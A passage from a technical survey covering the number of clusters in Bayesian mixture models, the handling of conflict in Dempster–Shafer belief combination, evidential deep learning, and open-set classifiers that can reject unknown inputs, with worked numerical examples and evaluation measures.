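At this sample size, the assumed shape matters much more than the choice between the two priors. Cai and colleagues used diagonal covariances in their experiments, so a better shape might have slowed the growth they found, but only an exactly correct one could have stopped it.

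### Whether the count is needed

A model may give the wrong number of clusters and still estimate the overall distribution of the data well. According to Miller and Harrison, the error lies in treating that number as the number of groups in the data. Someone who wants to predict the next measurement or find unusual ones can ignore the number of components.

The clusters may also be informative. Chaumeny and colleagues found that the diagonal model mostly split the full model's clusters into pieces. Its clusters are therefore nearly as useful for finding similar cells, but the 16 clusters do not correspond to 16 cell types.

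### A prior on the concentration parameter

Miller and Harrison's results assume a fixed α. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) that a suitable prior on α can restore convergence to the true number of clusters. The posterior of α then shrinks towards zero as the data grow, which makes extra clusters less and less likely.

Their main theorem covers components that have the correct shape and a limited range, such as uniform distributions, with centres so far apart that the components do not overlap. For untruncated normal components, the proof covers only data in which every observation has the same value. The proofs therefore do not cover overlapping normal clusters, and Chaumeny and colleagues still found too many clusters in simulated data of this kind, with 10,000 points, after putting an exponential prior on α. *CliPS*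 (2026), which presents a method for identifying clusters, nevertheless includes a prior on α among current strategies for choosing the number of clusters.

### Merging after the fact

Another approach is to fit the model first and remove extra clusters afterwards. In 2019, Guha, Ho and Nguyen published a method that merges small clusters and converges to the true number of clusters. It requires a theoretical convergence rate that depends on the model. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* extends the method to a wider range of priors.

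Merging small clusters works when the extra clusters are small. Chaumeny and colleagues simulated data from four clusters whose shapes matched the model's assumptions. The Dirichlet process posterior often favoured more than four clusters, but two methods of choosing a representative clustering gave exactly four in all 50 data sets.

They then fitted components with diagonal covariances to the same kind of data, in which one cluster was tilted. The better of these two methods gave seven clusters in most cases. In the example they show, the model covered the tilted cluster with four overlapping components. None of the four was tiny, so a rule that merges small clusters would not reunite them. Merging overlapping clusters might, but it could also combine real groups that overlap.

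### Tolerating a stated amount of misfit

The coarsened posterior, which Miller and Dunson introduced in 2019, assumes only that the data are close to data the model could have produced. In practice, it is approximated by raising the likelihood to the power *a*/(*a* + *n*), where *n* is the number of observations and *a* is a constant. The data then have no more weight than *a* observations would, however large *n* becomes. In the Laplace example, setting *a* to 100 limits the second component's advantage in log odds to 6.5.

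The power on the likelihood has to fall as the data grow. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Power Posteriors Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that with a fixed power the number of components still grows without limit. A power of one half, for example, halves the benefit of each extra component, but that benefit is still proportional to the number of data points.

Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, point out that the coarsened posterior has no formal guarantee of finding the right number and can fail in simple cases. Their own method, ACDC, puts the tolerance on each component separately:

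1. Fit the model with one component, two components and so on.
2. For each component, measure the divergence between its fitted shape and the data assigned to it.
3. Subtract a tolerance ρ from each divergence, replace negative results with zero, and add them up.
4. Choose the smallest number of components that gives the lowest total.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the method selects one normal component for the Laplace data at any sample size, because that component's divergence from the Laplace distribution is 0.072, which is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, it selects two. Li and colleagues prove that the method finds the true number of components as the sample grows if the tolerance ρ equals the largest misfit of any true component and every model with too few components fits badly enough.

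The difficulty is choosing ρ. Li and colleagues used 12 data sets of blood cells that experts had sorted by hand, choosing ρ on the first six and testing it on the rest. ACDC and the coarsened posterior both had an average accuracy of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but ACDC took 2 hours and the coarsened posterior took 30. The elbow method, a rule of thumb from 1953 in which one stops adding clusters when the fit no longer improves much, did slightly better, with 0.95.

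On 80 collections of mouse cells with known types, ACDC's median error was two types too many with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of misfit, and one too few with a different measure. Both are good results for a difficult task, but the estimated number of types still depends on how much misfit the analyst tolerates.

### More flexible shapes

Allowing components more flexible shapes addresses the cause of a wrong count directly. *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) fits a mixture of regressions and estimates the shape of the errors from the data. In simulations, the version that assumed normal errors tended to find too many components when the true errors were not normal, especially when the data contained outliers. The flexible version chose the number more reliably.

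*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) keeps normal components but limits the influence of distant points. On simulated data with three groups, its method found three clusters, while the ordinary likelihood found five. However, the test discarded every component with a weight of 0.1 or less. The same rule would have discarded a real cluster that contained 1% of the points in Chaumeny and colleagues' simulations.

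If a component can take any shape, one component can fit any data set, so the data cannot determine the number of components. The analyst has to restrict the shapes, for example to those with a single peak, and real groups may violate that restriction too.

### Checking a count

An analyst who needs a count can test how far it depends on the assumptions:

1. Refit the model on nested random subsets, such as an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data. If the most probable number keeps rising, it partly reflects the sample size.
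2. Look at where the new components appear. A rise can be genuine, since a random subset of 100 cells has a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of the total. A new component far from the others may be a rare group, while one that overlaps an old component is more likely to be correcting its shape.
3. Simulate data of the same sizes from a fitted model with a plausible number of components, and refit those. If the count stays level for the simulated data but climbs for the real data, the assumed shapes are probably wrong.
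4. Change the shapes, for example from diagonal to full covariances. A fall from 16 to 8, as with the mouse cells, means that the first count mostly reflected the shape.
5. If the prior has an upper limit and the posterior sits at it, raise the limit and refit.
6. If similar data with known groups exist, use them to choose a tolerance for misfit. Otherwise, try a range of tolerances and report the counts together with the tolerances that produced them.

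## Leaving belief unassigned when sources conflict

A mixture model divides each data point among its clusters with probabilities that add up to 1, even if the point fits none of them. Dempster–Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, can leave some belief undivided. Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed it in 1976. It is mainly used to combine reports from several sources, such as sensors or experts.

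### Mass on sets of hypotheses

The theory starts with a frame, which is a list of hypotheses that exclude one another. Each source divides a total mass of 1 among sets of hypotheses. Mass on a set supports the set as a whole without favouring any member. The support for a set X then has a lower and an upper value:

belief in X = total mass on the non-empty sets that lie entirely within X

plausibility of X = total mass on the sets that share at least one hypothesis with X

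Suppose an engineer's frame contains faults A, B and C, and a sensor puts a mass of 0.5 on {A}, 0.3 on {A, B} and 0.2 on {A, B, C}. Fault A has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, while fault B has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5. The 0.2 on the whole frame represents ignorance about which listed fault is correct. A report with all its mass on the whole frame carries no information. A probability of one third for each fault could also represent total ignorance, or it could reflect good evidence that the faults are equally common.

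To combine two reports, a program multiplies each mass in one by each mass in the other and assigns the product to the hypotheses that the two sets share. If a second sensor puts 0.6 on {B, C} and 0.4 on the whole frame, the product for {A, B} and {B, C} is 0.18, which goes to {B}. {A} and {B, C} share no hypotheses, so their product of 0.3 goes to the empty set. Dempster's rule deletes this mass and divides the others by 0.7 so that they add up to 1 again. The conjunctive rule of Philippe Smets's transferable belief model leaves it on the empty set. Martin (2017) points out in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that both rules assume the sources are reliable and independent.

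### Two doctors who disagree

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1984. One doctor gives a patient's possible meningitis a mass of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Another gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The products are:

| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, empty set | 0.0099, empty set |
| Tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, empty set | 0.0001, tumour |

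Two doctors each assign a mass of 0.01 to a tumour and 0.99 to a different diagnosis. The conjunctive rule assigns 0.0001 to the tumour and 0.9999 to the empty set. Dempster's rule then divides by 0.0001, which gives the tumour a mass of 1 even though both doctors thought it improbable. The result would be the same if each doctor had assigned 0.4 to the tumour and 0.6 to the other diagnosis.

The result follows from each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a mass of zero, which rules out both diagnoses and leaves only a tumour. When all the mass is on single hypotheses, Dempster's rule multiplies and rescales as Bayes' rule does, so it picks the least bad explanation, as Bayes' rule did for the engineer's three faults. If each doctor moved a mass of just 0.001 from their own diagnosis to the other's, belief in a tumour would fall from 1 to 0.05.

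Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh's example is misleading because of how it models the doctors' opinions. R Project's *Zadeh Example* uses a revised model and gets odds of 50 to 1 in favour of meningitis or concussion over a tumour. *DSmT*, which proposes a rival theory, objects that one of Haenni's solutions lets the patient have several diseases at once, which Zadeh excluded.

### A missing disease or a mistaken doctor

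*The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013; first published in 1992) defends leaving mass on the empty set. Smets argues that this mass can represent belief that would have gone to possibilities nobody had thought to list. It also measures contradiction in the evidence, which rescaling hides. He gave up rescaling after a discussion with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in 1980.

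One of Smets's arguments concerns plausibility, which he defines as the most support the evidence could ever give. If the engineer learns that fault A is impossible, the first sensor's 0.5 on {A} moves to the empty set and the plausibility of {B, C} stays at 0.5. Rescaling would raise it to 1, above the supposed maximum. Smets concedes that the argument depends on his definition.

He also imagines a random device that selects one of two belief functions, and requires that updating their average give the same result as averaging the two after updating. Only the unscaled rule meets this requirement. But ordinary probability doesn't meet it, because new evidence also changes how probable it is that the device selected each one. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts Bayes' rule.

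Reading the conflict as support for an unlisted disease is equivalent to adding "or something else" to everything the doctors report. The first doctor's 0.99 then goes to {meningitis, something else} and the second's to {concussion, something else}. Those sets have only "something else" in common, which ends up with a mass of 0.9999. This reading makes sense only if neither doctor's evidence counts against an unlisted disease.

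*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) rejects Smets's reading. It treats the conflict as a sign that the experts' observations were inconsistent, and objects that under an open-world assumption an expert can never be wrong. Martin adds that conflict may also arise because the sources are not independent or because they describe different things. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* describes how Smets used the last possibility to work out which sensor reports concerned the same object. He looked for a grouping that reduced the conflict to an acceptable level. This is a form of data association.

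Conflict also builds up when many sources roughly agree. Suppose half of them give A a mass of 0.95 and B 0.05, and the other half give A 0.85 and B 0.15:

| Number of sources | Mass on the empty set | Belief in A under Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.657 | above 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.882 | above 0.9999 |
| 50 | 0.995 | above 0.9999 |

Although every source favours A, combining 86 of them puts 0.9999 on the empty set, the same mass as with the two doctors. Fifty copies of a single report with masses of 0.9 and 0.1 would also put 0.995 there. Mass on the empty set stays there in every later combination, because the empty set shares no elements with any other set. Zhou, Martin and Pan (2018) conclude in *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* that a value near 1 doesn't show whether the sources really conflict.

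### Discounting, other rules and "something else"

If the sources may be unreliable, one can discount them before combining them. With a reliability of 0.9, a program multiplies each mass by 0.9 and moves the remaining 0.1 to the whole frame. After discounting both doctors this way, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.47 to meningitis, 0.47 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour.

Martin suggests estimating a source's reliability from its past errors or, if there are no records, from how much it conflicts with the other sources. The second method penalises a dissenting source, which may be the only one to have detected something new. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* also argues that discounting can't solve every problem with the rule, since two equally reliable sources may still conflict.

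Yager's rule instead moves the conflicting belief to the whole frame, where it represents ignorance among the listed hypotheses. Dubois and Prade's rule moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, assuming that at least one source is right. For overlapping evidence, Denœux (2007) proposes a "cautious" rule in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* that leaves a report unchanged when it is combined with itself. Zhou and colleagues first combine sources that share a view, then discount each group according to its size, assuming that at least half the sources are reliable. Martin argues that no rule is best in general and that the choice should depend on the likely cause of the conflict.

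One can also add "something else" to the frame as a hypothesis, which *Une nouvelle règle de combinaison répartissant le conflit* (2008) calls hedging. If each doctor moves a mass of 0.01 from their main diagnosis to "something else", Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 0.5, but if each moves 0.05, its belief rises to 0.96. This is Barnard's difficulty again, because the conclusion depends on a number that the doctors have little basis for choosing.

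### Making a decision

To choose an action, Smets converts masses into what he calls pignistic probabilities. Each set's mass is shared equally among its members, and the results are divided by 1 minus the mass on the empty set:

probability of h = sum over the sets X that contain h of m(X) ÷ (|X| × (1 − m(∅)))

Here m(X) is the mass on X, |X| is the number of hypotheses in it, and ∅ is the empty set. For Zadeh's patient, the results are:

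| Method | Where most of the mass is | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | tumour | 1 |
| Smets | empty set | 1 |
| Yager | whole frame | 0.33 |
| Dubois and Prade | {meningitis, concussion} | 0.01 |
| Discounting by 10%, then Dempster | meningitis and concussion, separately | 0.03 |

Smets's method therefore leads to the same decision as Dempster's. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) criticises it for merely postponing the rescaling. However, the method lets someone check the mass on the empty set before converting, and order another test instead of treating a tumour. Smets gives no sharp limit for acceptable conflict. Any threshold for declining to answer should depend on the number of sources, since ten sources that all favour A can put a mass of 0.66 on the empty set.

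### Combining classifiers with different lists

Two classifiers can conflict just because they were trained on different classes. *FNBT* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on measurements of iris flowers. One training set contained only setosa and versicolor, and the other contained only versicolor and virginica. Dempster's rule classified every flower as versicolor, the only species in both training sets.

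Their method first combines the lists. It then reinterprets the first classifier's mass on setosa as evidence against versicolor, the only alternative that classifier knew, and moves it to {setosa, virginica}. After treating all the masses this way, it applies Dempster's rule and picks the most plausible class. The table shows the share of correct answers on the irises and on two similar data sets:

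| Method | Iris | Seeds | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 33% | 33% | 39% |
| Smets | 33% | 21% | 28% |
| Best rival method | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| He and colleagues | 93% | 83% | 86% |

The iris test used only 30 flowers. The comparison also puts Smets's method at a disadvantage, because the empty set counted as an answer that could never be correct, although it may have been a useful warning. The method of He et al. succeeds because the two lists together cover all three species, but it would still give a fourth species one of those three names.

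### Evidential deep learning

Neural networks can also produce masses. In evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, a network outputs an amount of evidence for each of K classes instead of softmax confidences. *probly* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

αₖ = evidence for class k + 1

probability of class k = αₖ ÷ S, where S is the sum of all the α values

vacuity = K ÷ S

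The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Vacuity corresponds to mass on the whole frame. With three classes and 27 units of evidence for one of them, S is 30, the vacuity is 0.1, and that class has a probability of 0.93. Splitting the same evidence equally between two classes leaves the vacuity at 0.1, because vacuity depends on the amount of evidence and not on the conflict within it.

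The network assigns no mass to the empty set, so for an input from an unknown class, it can at most indicate uncertainty about which listed class is right. It does so only if the input produces little evidence, which training on known classes alone does not guarantee.

Uncertainty due to a lack of data should shrink as data accumulate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that in many of these methods it does not. For a common group of training objectives, the ideal output is

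αₖ = 1 + ν × (true probability of class k)

where ν is a constant that the user sets. The ideal vacuity is then K/(K + ν). With ten classes and ν = 100, it is 0.09 whether the network has seen a thousand photographs or a million. Sensoy's original objective has no such simple formula, but its target is also independent of the amount of data. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the reported uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

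The uncertainty values may still rank inputs usefully. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) notes that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative uncertainty, and Shen and colleagues regard the methods as detectors of this kind. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism but defends evidential learning as a practical heuristic. Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The final network's uncertainty does shrink with more data, but training takes more computation.

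Even the rankings can mislead if the number of classes varies. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) examined language models that answer multiple-choice questions. It scored vacuity by the probability that a random question from an unfamiliar data set had higher vacuity than a random one from the familiar set, so 0.5 is chance. Published code had assumed five answer options for some unfamiliar questions that almost always had four. Correcting this lowered the score for one set of science questions from 0.855 to 0.546. With the correct number of options, the score was 0.918 for mathematics questions, which differed more from the training data.

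Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, built an image classifier in which three output layers act as separate sources. He compared Dempster's rule with Yager's, using the mass on the whole frame to detect images from seven unfamiliar data sets. The scores have the same meaning as McNamara's:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.653 |
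| Three sources, Yager's rule | 0.860 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.895 |
| Three sources, Dempster's rule | 0.912 |
| Five separate networks | 0.954 |

Discarding the conflict therefore worked better here than counting it as ignorance. Yager's rule did assign more mass to the whole frame for the tenth of the familiar photographs that people disagreed about most, an average of 0.044 compared with 0.005 under Dempster's rule. But 0.044 is still low given that disagreement, and the two rules ranked the photographs about equally well.

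The three layers all use the same features from one network, so they are far from independent sources. Sulc's classifier learns how reliable each layer is and discounts it accordingly. But when he added random noise to one layer's input features, that layer's estimated reliability stayed above 0.9999.

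## Building a classifier that can answer "none of the above"

An evidential network has no output for an unlisted class. An open-set classifier can reject an input from such a class, usually by comparing a rejection score with a threshold. Methods differ mainly in what they assume about the unknown classes.

### Open space risk and openness

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), gave the task its standard definition. A classifier should make few errors on the known classes while claiming as little as possible of the open space, which is the region far from any training data. For a single class, they define

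open space risk = volume of open space assigned to the class ÷ total volume assigned to the class

and training looks for the classifier that minimises

open space risk + λ × error on the training data

where λ is a constant that sets the balance between the two. Volume is a substitute for a probability that nobody knows. Far from the data there is no reason to prefer one label to another, so the definition treats every part of open space as equally risky.

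Suppose that a program describes each image by two numbers, called features, and that the training images of one class fill a disc of radius 1. Everything outside the disc is open space, up to an outer limit that the modeller has to choose:

| Region assigned to the class | Risk with an outer limit of 10 | Risk with an outer limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| everything on one side of a line that touches the disc | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
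| a strip of width 2 that contains the disc | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| a disc of radius 1.5 with the same centre | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The first row describes a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the line or plane that leaves the widest gap between them. The SVM assigns half of all space to the class, including points far from any example. Only the larger disc has a risk that does not depend on the outer limit.

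Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the classifier has to name. If a classifier is trained to name 50 types of aircraft, openness is 18% when the test includes 100 types and 69% when it includes 1,000. The formula doesn't account for how similar the classes are. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that adding thousands of randomly chosen unknown classes made a task only slightly harder, while choosing ones that resembled the known classes made it much harder.

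### Chow's rule and doubt between known classes

Engineers had studied classifiers that may decline to answer since C. K. Chow's work of 1957, but for a different purpose. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a refusal. Naming a class with probability p then has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so Chow's rule is to refuse when the most probable class has a probability below 1 − c.

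With two classes and c = 0.2, the classifier refuses to answer if neither class has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls this ambiguity rejection, and uses the term novelty rejection for refusing inputs from regions with little or no training data. A classifier that has only ambiguity rejection can still accept inputs far from its training data. Suppose a classifier distinguishes two types of aircraft by a single feature x, gives the second type a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and has training examples between −5 and 5. With c = 0.2, it refuses to answer when x is between −1.4 and 1.4. An input at 20 is far from every training example,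 but the classifier assigns it to the second type with a probability of 0.999999998.

Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, describe the same problem in SVMs, whose confidence increases with distance from the decision boundary. Chow's rule minimises the expected loss if the probabilities are correct, but no division of probability among the listed classes is correct for an input that belongs to none of them.

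### Support vector machines with limited regions

The method that Scheirer and colleagues proposed, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's and assigns the class only to the slab between them. Training starts with an ordinary linear SVM and places the second plane at the class's highest-scoring example. The program then moves both planes step by step to reduce the sum of the training error and a penalty, whose main part is

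slab width ÷ data width + data width ÷ slab width

The data width is the distance between the two planes that just enclose the class's examples. The penalty is 2 when the slab is that wide, and 2.5 when it is twice or half as wide. The penalty therefore discourages slabs that cover too much space or fit the examples too tightly.

As the outer limit grows, the slab's share of all space falls to zero, and Scheirer and colleagues conclude that its open space risk is zero under a simple model. But their definition of that risk is the ratio of the slab's open part to the whole slab, which approaches 1 for the strip in the table. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) also objects that the slab still occupies infinite space.

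An SVM with a Gaussian kernel can confine a class to a finite region. An input's score is a constant b plus contributions from the training examples, each of which shrinks as the input gets farther from that example. Far from all the examples, the score is close to b, so the classifier rejects the input if b is negative. Ordinary training does not ensure that b is negative, so bounded versions must add this requirement. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes a related design, the compact abating probability model, in which the probability of belonging to a class falls with distance from the known data.

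One-class SVMs learn only from examples of the target class. With a linear kernel they still accept half of the feature space, and with a Gaussian kernel they often fit the training examples too closely, so they reject new members of the class.

### OpenMax step by step

In 2016 Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax function at the end of a trained network. It works with the raw class scores, or logits, and starts by learning what they normally look like:

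1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance of each of these images from its class average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances in each class. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

For a new image, the program then takes these steps:

4. Rank the classes by logit. For each of the top α classes, use the Weibull distribution to calculate F, the probability that a distance would be smaller than this image's. A value near 1 marks the image as an outlier for that class.
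5. Multiply the logit of the class at rank i by 1 − F × (α − i)/α.
6. Add up the amounts removed from the logits. The sum is the logit of a new output, "unknown".
7. Apply softmax to all the outputs. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The paper's printed formula for step 5 has 1 − F where the text describes F. Taken literally, the formula would penalise typical images instead of outliers.

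The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in samples. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that the Weibull is one of only three families of distributions that the rescaled maximum of a growing sample can converge to, whatever the original data looked like.

Suppose there are three classes, α is 3, and an image has logits of 9, 3 and 0. Softmax gives the first class a confidence of 0.997. If the image is far from every class average, with F = 0.9 for all three, the multipliers are 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The logits fall to 3.6, 2.1 and 0, and "unknown" receives the amount removed, 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3, which gives it a probability of 0.92. If F is instead 0.05 for the first class, as it might be for a typical member, and still 0.9 for the others, the first class has a probability of 0.998.

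Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an unlisted class closely related to a listed one, such as another species of shark, may produce logits too similar to the listed class's for the distances to separate them, so they kept the threshold in step 7. They also tuned the settings on a sample of images from unlisted classes, so the method makes some assumptions about what unknowns look like. In their test on 80,000 images, OpenMax gave 3,450 more correct answers than a threshold on softmax.

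### Scores from an ordinary classifier

The simplest open-set classifier is an ordinary one that rejects an image when its highest softmax probability is below a threshold. Vaze and colleagues propose using the highest logit instead. The two scores can disagree in both directions:

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 | 2 |
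| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 | 12 |
| 12, 11.9, 11.8 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.37 | 12 |

The first two rows differ only in the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. That level is useful evidence because images of unknown classes tend to produce weaker features, which usually lead to lower logits. But softmax keeps some of this evidence. For example, halving the logits in the second row lowers the highest probability from 0.67 to 0.51.

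The maximum logit wrongly accepts the image in the third row, which could belong to any of three classes. Chow's rule would reject it at any reasonable threshold. A system that has to handle both novelty and ambiguity can use a separate threshold for each.

A related score, energy, is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. It is 2.41 for the first row and 12.41 for the second, so it also preserves the overall level of the logits.

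Other scores measure distance in the network's feature space, for example to the nearest class average or to the nearest training images. Prototype methods learn a representative point for each class during training. Reciprocal-point methods instead learn a point for each class that represents everything outside it. The further an image is from a class's reciprocal point, the more likely it is to belong to that class, and the program rejects images that are close to all of these points.

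How well a distance score works depends on the features it uses. *Open Horizons* (2025) found that two distance scores did about as well as chance with features from two standard image networks, but were among the best scores with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

### Training with examples of unknowns

A developer can also collect images from outside the known classes and train with them. The most direct method adds an extra output for these images. Outlier exposure instead trains the network to give them equal probability in each known class, and the objectosphere method also pushes their feature vectors towards zero.

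*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, November 2026) shows how the last two methods can fail. If the outliers resemble a known class, training pulls the features of that class towards zero as well. The paper demonstrated this using handwritten digits as the known classes and outliers that looked like a 1 or a 9. Depending on the score, networks trained with these methods accepted and correctly named only 58% to 89% of the 1s, but more than 96% of the digits that had no lookalikes.

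An extra output avoids the collapse because the network must also classify outliers with high confidence. With 100 outputs, a logit that exceeds every other by 9.2 guarantees a probability of at least 0.99. Features close to zero cannot produce such a gap, since the weights that turn features into logits are usually small.

Developers without real outliers can generate synthetic ones. One method creates images that resemble the training set but belong to none of its classes, and another creates points that lie equally far from all the reciprocal points. This avoids collecting outliers, but the generator then determines which unknowns the classifier is trained on. Vaze and colleagues found that the second method took too much compute to train for their larger tests.

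The main options differ as follows:

| Method | Assumption about unknowns | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | there are none | known classes | lowest expected cost if the probabilities are correct |
| 1-vs-set machine | they lie outside a slab | the target class, and usually some others | none, since the slab is infinite |
| Bounded SVM | they lie far from the training data | known classes | the accepted region is finite |
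| OpenMax | their logits are far from the class averages | known classes, and some unknowns for tuning | bounded open space risk, measured on the logits |
| Distance to averages or neighbours | their features differ from known ones | known classes | a finite region for ordinary distances, but not for angles |
| Maximum softmax | they leave the network undecided | known classes | none |
| Maximum logit | they produce low logits | known classes | none |
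| Real outliers in training | they resemble the outliers | known classes and outliers | none for other unknowns |
| Generated outliers | they resemble the generated examples | known classes | none for other unknowns |

Every method except Chow's rule also needs a threshold, which developers can set so that the program accepts, say, 95% of new images from the known classes. This fixes the share of known images the program wrongly rejects, but it doesn't limit how many unknown images the program accepts.

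### Why bounded open space risk does not bound errors

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk "as measured in the AV feature space". AV stands for activation vector, their name for the vector of logits. The theorem concerns volume in that space, so it does not bound the error rate, which depends on where the features of real images fall.

In the two-feature example, the disc of radius 1.5 covers only 0.02% of the area within the outer limit of 100, so the classifier would wrongly accept about one in 4,400 unknown images if their features were spread evenly over that area. But suppose the images come from an unlisted class that the network can barely distinguish from the known one, and their features are normally distributed around the same centre with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The classifier would then accept 68% of them, although the open space risk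 is unchanged.

*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) shows that the guarantee is also too easy to obtain. Pixels have a limited range, so the features that a typical network computes from them do too. One can therefore take any classifier, add a rule that rejects features outside that range, and prove that its open space risk is bounded. No image can trigger the rule, so the classifier makes the same decisions as before. Terrance Boult, who helped introduce the definition in 2013, co-wrote the paper. The paper adds that overlap between the features of known and unknown classes is at least as serious a problem as features far from the data.

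No score can fix such an overlap, because if a network gives a listed and an unlisted bird the same features, every score calculated from those features is the same for both. Telling them apart requires better features or additional information, such as the bird's song.

A guarantee about errors requires an assumption about which inputs will arrive. Xie and colleagues can give one for their prediction sets, which can include a "joker" for unseen classes, because they assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Bounding open space risk requires no such assumption, so it implies little about the error rate.

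### What has survived by 2026

The SVM methods are now mainly of historical interest, although the definition introduced with them is still standard. Bendale and Boult found OpenMax more accurate than a 1-vs-set machine applied to the same network's outputs. OpenMax is still a common baseline but rarely the best choice. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), a study of recognising individual cows by their muzzles, it scored nearly eight points below plain cosine similarity at a strict threshold.

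The simple scores have lasted better. Vaze and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ordinary classifier could match the best specialised methods if it was trained better and used the maximum logit as its score. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) still lists the maximum softmax and its variants as common baselines.

Much current research improves the features before applying a score. In the usual procedure, as described in *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the network first learns to place images of the same class close together and different classes far apart. The developer then freezes the network, trains a simple classifier on its features and adds a rejection score. Compact classes leave more of the feature space free for unknowns, which is the aim of the 2013 definition. However, the training cannot ensure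 that images of unknown classes fall there.

Van den Bergh and colleagues tested five training methods with five scores and found that the best combination depends on the data available. If there are no sample outliers, the benefits of better training and a better score add up, so developers can choose the two separately. When the available outliers resemble the known classes, they recommend an extra output combined with PostMax or GHOST, two recent scores that account for the strength of the features.

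No score is reliably the best, even among recent ones. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), PostMax was the best of nine scores at separating known from unknown species in African wildlife photographs, but on Swedish photographs it did worse than the maximum softmax.

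## Testing a rejection rule and finding its confident errors

Developers have to test a rejection rule on the kind of input they expect in use, because a score that works on African wildlife photographs can fail on Swedish ones. The test result depends on the measure used, how common unknown inputs are and, most of all, which unknowns the test contains.

### Three measures

Suppose a test has four images of known classes, with scores of 12, 10, 9 and 5, and four images of unknown classes, with scores of 11, 6, 4 and 2. The program accepts images with high scores and rejects those with low ones. The classifier correctly names every known image except the one that scores 9.

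AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. The known image scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The false-positive rate at fixed recall is the share of unknown images that the program accepts when its threshold is set to accept a given share of known ones, usually 95%. With a threshold of 9, the program accepts three of the four known images and one of the four unknown ones, so its false-positive rate at 75% recall is 25%.

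The open-set classification rate (OSCR) also depends on whether the program names known images correctly. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho, 2025) defines it as the area under the curve that plots the share of known images the program accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. This area equals the share of pairs of one known and one unknown image in which the known image has both the higher score and the right name, here 9 of 16, or 0.56. OSCR cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy on known classes, which is 0.75 here.

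### Setting a threshold without unknowns

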